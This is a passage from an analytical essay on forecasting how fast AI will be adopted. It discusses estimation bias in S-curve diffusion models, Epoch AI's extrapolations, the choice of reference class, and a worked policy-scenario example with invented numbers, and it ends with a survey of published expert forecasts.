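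This could have meant that the Bass model was wrong for those products. To test that, Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial data from the model itself, so they knew that the model was correct and what the true values were. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisy, when there were few observations and when adoption was still far from its ceiling, and all three are true of Microsoft's series.

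Errors in the ceiling and in q tend to occur together because a steep climb to a low ceiling and a gentle climb to a high one look alike at first. The same trade-off appears in the projection from Microsoft's figures, where lowering the ceiling from 100% to 30% more than doubles b. If the true ceiling for AI use were 60%, an estimate 20% too low would be 48%, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that adoption would never reach 50%.

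When Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted more flexible models with extra parameters to data on six innovations, the estimates drifted more than they had with the simpler model. Adding a term for government policy to a model fitted to one short series of AI figures could therefore make its forecast less reliable, even though policy matters.

A forecaster can't correct for the bias by raising every early ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, used a more general model in which people differ in their readiness to buy. They found that the estimates could drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the adoption curve was skewed towards early or late buyers. Nobody knows yet which way the curve for AI is skewed.

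Early fits also look more precise than they are. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, simulated two common ways of estimating the model and found that both seriously overstated the precision of their results. Twelve series on the spread of compact discs showed the same kind of bias, and their alternative method forecast those series more accurately. Even with better methods, a narrow margin of error around an early S-curve deserves suspicion.

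### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasts based on trends across many technologies would have badly underestimated how quickly people took up ChatGPT. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used data on when American households acquired electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods. The time a technology took to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years for one introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for one introduced in 2000, but the time to reach 10% showed no clear decline.

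Extending these trends to 2022 implies that ChatGPT would take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 12 years to reach 50%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% used it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. This estimate assumes that Americans make up the same share of ChatGPT's users as of its website visits. Microsoft's figure is lower, at about 25% of working-age Americans in early 2025 for all the AI services it counted, but would still be far ahead of the trend.

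ChatGPT had an advantage because it ran on equipment people already owned, but a forecaster in 2022 could still have made this prediction in good faith and been wrong by a factor of four. The error was in the number of people using a product, so it does not show that forecasts of reorganisation inside firms would be equally wrong.

Assumed ceilings can also turn out too low. Gruber and Verboven's ceiling of 45% for mobile phones was far above actual use in most countries when their data ended in 1997. The world now has more mobile subscriptions than people, although many people have more than one. The low ceiling mattered little for their comparison of policies, but someone who had used it to plan network capacity would have built far too little.

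Forecasts of AI adoption by firms can depend more on which firms are sampled than on which curve is fitted. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards. By this measure, nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products in mid-2025, and the curve projected about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI adjusted for Ramp's many customers in technology and finance but warned that Ramp's customers might still be early adopters.

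Census Bureau data show a much lower level, with about 18% of American firms having adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In another survey, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work that November. The Census figure had grown by 68% in the year to September, but the bureau then changed its method, so a curve fitted across the change would mix real growth with the effect of the new method. It is too early to know whether the 80% forecast will prove correct, and the answer may depend on which data the forecaster uses to check it.

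### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

All these extrapolations depend on a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a typical rate, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. A forecaster who uses household goods would expect a new technology to reach half of its users in 12 years. American factories took 30 years to go from 5% to 78% electric power, while Argentine soybean growers took three years to go from 10% to 90% GM seed. The data don't show which of these cases AI most resembles.

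**Data sets consist mostly of successes.** Suppose ten products each reach 10% of households. Six go on to reach 70%, after 15 years on average, and four stall at 20%. A data set limited to products that reached 70% would show the 15-year average but not the 40% chance that a product at 10% would stall. Epoch AI limited its main trends to such products, which excluded even the internet because the data ended in 2005, before the internet had reached 70%. Epoch AI acknowledged the selection bias and reported that the bias did not substantially change its conclusions.

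This problem is less serious for a forecast of chatbot use, because generative AI has already passed the stage at which many products fail. Transformative AI has not reached that point, and a system capable of transforming the economy could still find few buyers because of its cost, its errors or legal limits on its use.

**Researchers choose a technology's start date after it has succeeded.** They can see which early version led to the successful product, whereas a forecaster has to guess. Epoch AI considered counting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, which would add only two years to the time AI took to reach 100 million users. Counting from the first language models would add decades. A projection from Microsoft's figures doesn't need a start date because it uses only the current level and rate of growth. But this method can't be used for a technology that nobody uses yet,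 such as transformative AI.

**Countries are not independent observations.** The largest cross-country study covers 139 countries, but they buy from the same companies, copy one another's policies and go through the same recessions. If n observations all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in that study's adoption lags. If 0.58 roughly approximates the correlation between countries' lags for the same technology, the 139 countries provide only about 1.7 independent observations of each technology, and adding more countries could never raise that above 1.72. The useful sample for predicting a new technology is therefore much closer to the study's 31 technologies than to its thousands of technology-country combinations. Even those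 31 are not fully independent, because they include three generations of mobile network and the internet spread partly through personal computers.

**AI changes while it spreads.** Hybrid seed also improved over time, but a chatbot in 2026 is a very different product from the one released in 2022. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model how such changes can affect an S-curve. In their equations, each technology follows a logistic curve, but its ceiling rises when related technologies are more developed than it is, so growth can level off and then start again. For example, use of AI might stall at 30% of workers and then resume once cheaper chips or better robots made new uses possible. A forecaster who saw the pause would have mistaken 30% for the final ceiling.

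Roman and Bertolotti also add a model of investment, in which overinvestment in a technology can cause repeated booms and busts. Adoption of AI could then fall for a time, which a logistic curve does not allow. Their work is theoretical, and they assume that all technologies in the network grow by the same rules. They also measure performance, production or demand rather than share of users. Their work shows that a fixed ceiling is a strong assumption, but not how much AI's ceiling will move.

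**Transformative AI may belong to a different reference class from chatbots.** According to Exame, the AI Index reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI, but that the use of AI agents is still below 10% in most business functions. Chatbot adoption rates are weak evidence of how quickly firms will let agents run entire processes. Electric power is a better comparison because factories had to reorganise to make good use of it, although electric motors could not do any of the reorganising, as AI agents might.

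### Why past rates are still useful

The best argument for using past rates is that the alternatives have a weaker record. Without past rates, a forecaster has to reason from what AI could do, and can easily overlook obstacles that have not yet appeared. A factory owner in 1890 could have described the advantages of electric motors accurately without foreseeing that rebuilding factories to use them would take decades. Past rates include the effects of such obstacles, even those nobody foresaw.

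Expert judgement about AI is also unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys conducted a year apart. New information may justify some of this 48-year change, but its size makes it hard to treat either date as a firm estimate. Their review, which language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, also finds that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge whose methods work.

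Past adoption rates are most useful as a range. The overall average adoption lag of 41 years is a poor prediction for AI, but average lags for individual technologies in the same data range from 2 years for 4G networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships. ChatGPT's spread is surprising compared with the overall average, but much less so compared with the fastest cases. Using the full range also makes disagreement more precise. Someone who expects half the world's firms to reorganise around AI within five years has to explain why it will spread faster than almost every earlier technology, and an economist who expects this to take forty years has to explain why AI will spread more slowly than 4G did.

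This defence is weaker if AI changes what determined the past rates, which was mostly the time people needed to learn, invest and rearrange their work. If AI systems took over much of this, the historical range would no longer be relevant, and collecting more past cases would not help. Forecasters can decide in advance what evidence would suggest such a change. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. For adoption, a forecaster would also want to see firms outside the software industry reorganising faster than before.

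### A forecast that depends on governments

A forecast can combine uncertainty about the past pattern with uncertainty about government policy. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster estimates how many years after the first sale of a transformative AI system half the firms in a country will have reorganised around it. The forecaster gives a 60% probability that reorganisation will be the binding constraint, as it was with electric power, and a 40% probability that access will be.

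| | Each government sets its own policy (65%) | Governments open markets together (20%) | Governments agree strict limits (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation is the constraint (60%) | 20 years | 18 years | 35 years |
| Access is the constraint (40%) | 10 years | 6 years | 30 years |

If the constraint and the policy are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each outcome. For example, the chance that access is the constraint and governments open markets together is 40% × 20% = 8%. The average adoption time over all six outcomes is 18 years, and the median is 20. The chance of adoption within ten years is 34%, the total for the two fastest outcomes.

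The averages for each policy are more useful than the overall average. They are 16 years under separate policies, 13.2 years if governments open markets together and 33 years under strict limits. Opening markets together saves 2.8 years on average, and strict limits add 17. Finding out which constraint applies would change the estimated saving to either 2 or 4 years, but strict limits would cause a long delay in either case.

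The assumption of independence is doubtful, because governments may be more willing to open markets when they can see that lack of access is holding adoption back. If they do so with a probability of 35% when access is the constraint and 10% when reorganisation is, the overall probability is still 20%. If the probability of strict limits remains 15% in both cases, the average adoption time is 9.6 years when governments open markets together and 16.9 years when they act separately.

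The difference is now 7.3 years, although opening markets never saves more than 4. The rest arises because governments chose to open markets in situations where adoption would have been faster anyway. An investor who hears that governments have signed an agreement should expect adoption in 9.6 years, but a minister deciding whether to sign should expect the agreement to save between 2 and 4 years rather than 7.3.

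Publishing a forecast can also change the probabilities. A widely believed prediction of very fast adoption might lead governments to agree on limits, which would make the prediction wrong. Stating the adoption time separately for each policy reduces this problem, because readers can switch to another column of the table if the policy changes.

### What published forecasts predict

Few published forecasts contain numbers like those in the example. The closest ones cover AI use in a single country or group of countries, and most give one figure rather than one for each policy.

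In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This forecast measures the spread of AI by intensity of use rather than the number of users. It covers only the United States and gives no separate figures for different government policies.

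WAM reports that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of large firms. In its 2026 outlook, the OECD expects the share among large firms to be almost 80% above the average by 2030, down from 160% above it in 2025. Even if every large firm used AI in 2030, that gap would put the average across all firms at only about 56%.

The OECD expects the gap to persist "without targeted support", which implies that policy could narrow it. It recommends measures including wider access to cloud services, support for AI and data analytics, and open standards. Governments could adopt most of these alone, though open standards would help more if several countries chose the same ones. WAM does not project how much smaller the gap would be with such support. The S-curve that Epoch AI fitted to credit card data has no variable for policy.

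The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The working paper on the survey, by Karger and coauthors (2026), covers productivity, long-run growth, employment and wages.

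According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the average economist gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Most of the experts did not expect AI to transform the economy in the near term. This does not necessarily imply slow adoption, because modest effects could also result from fast adoption of tools that save each user little time. The 61% refers to technical progress, not to whether governments will cooperate or firms will adopt AI.

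The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* includes policy more directly, using simulations to 2040 to compare scenarios in which poorer economies catch up with richer ones to different degrees in technology and digital policy. The simulations assume how much poorer economies catch up and calculate the effects on trade and income. They can help a government judge what faster adoption would be worth, but not how likely it is or how much of it would require an international agreement.

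Forecasts of AI's capabilities are separate from forecasts of its adoption, even when the same organisations make both, because a single model in one laboratory could reach a given capability before any firm had bought it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 2037 for the public.

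A survey could address the question more directly by asking the same panel to forecast the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2035 under three policies: open trade with shared approval, separate national rules, and agreed limits. Each expert would also estimate the probability of each policy and name the obstacle they expect to determine the speed of adoption. The answers would be uncertain, but they would show whether experts disagree about what governments will do or about how much government policy would affect adoption.
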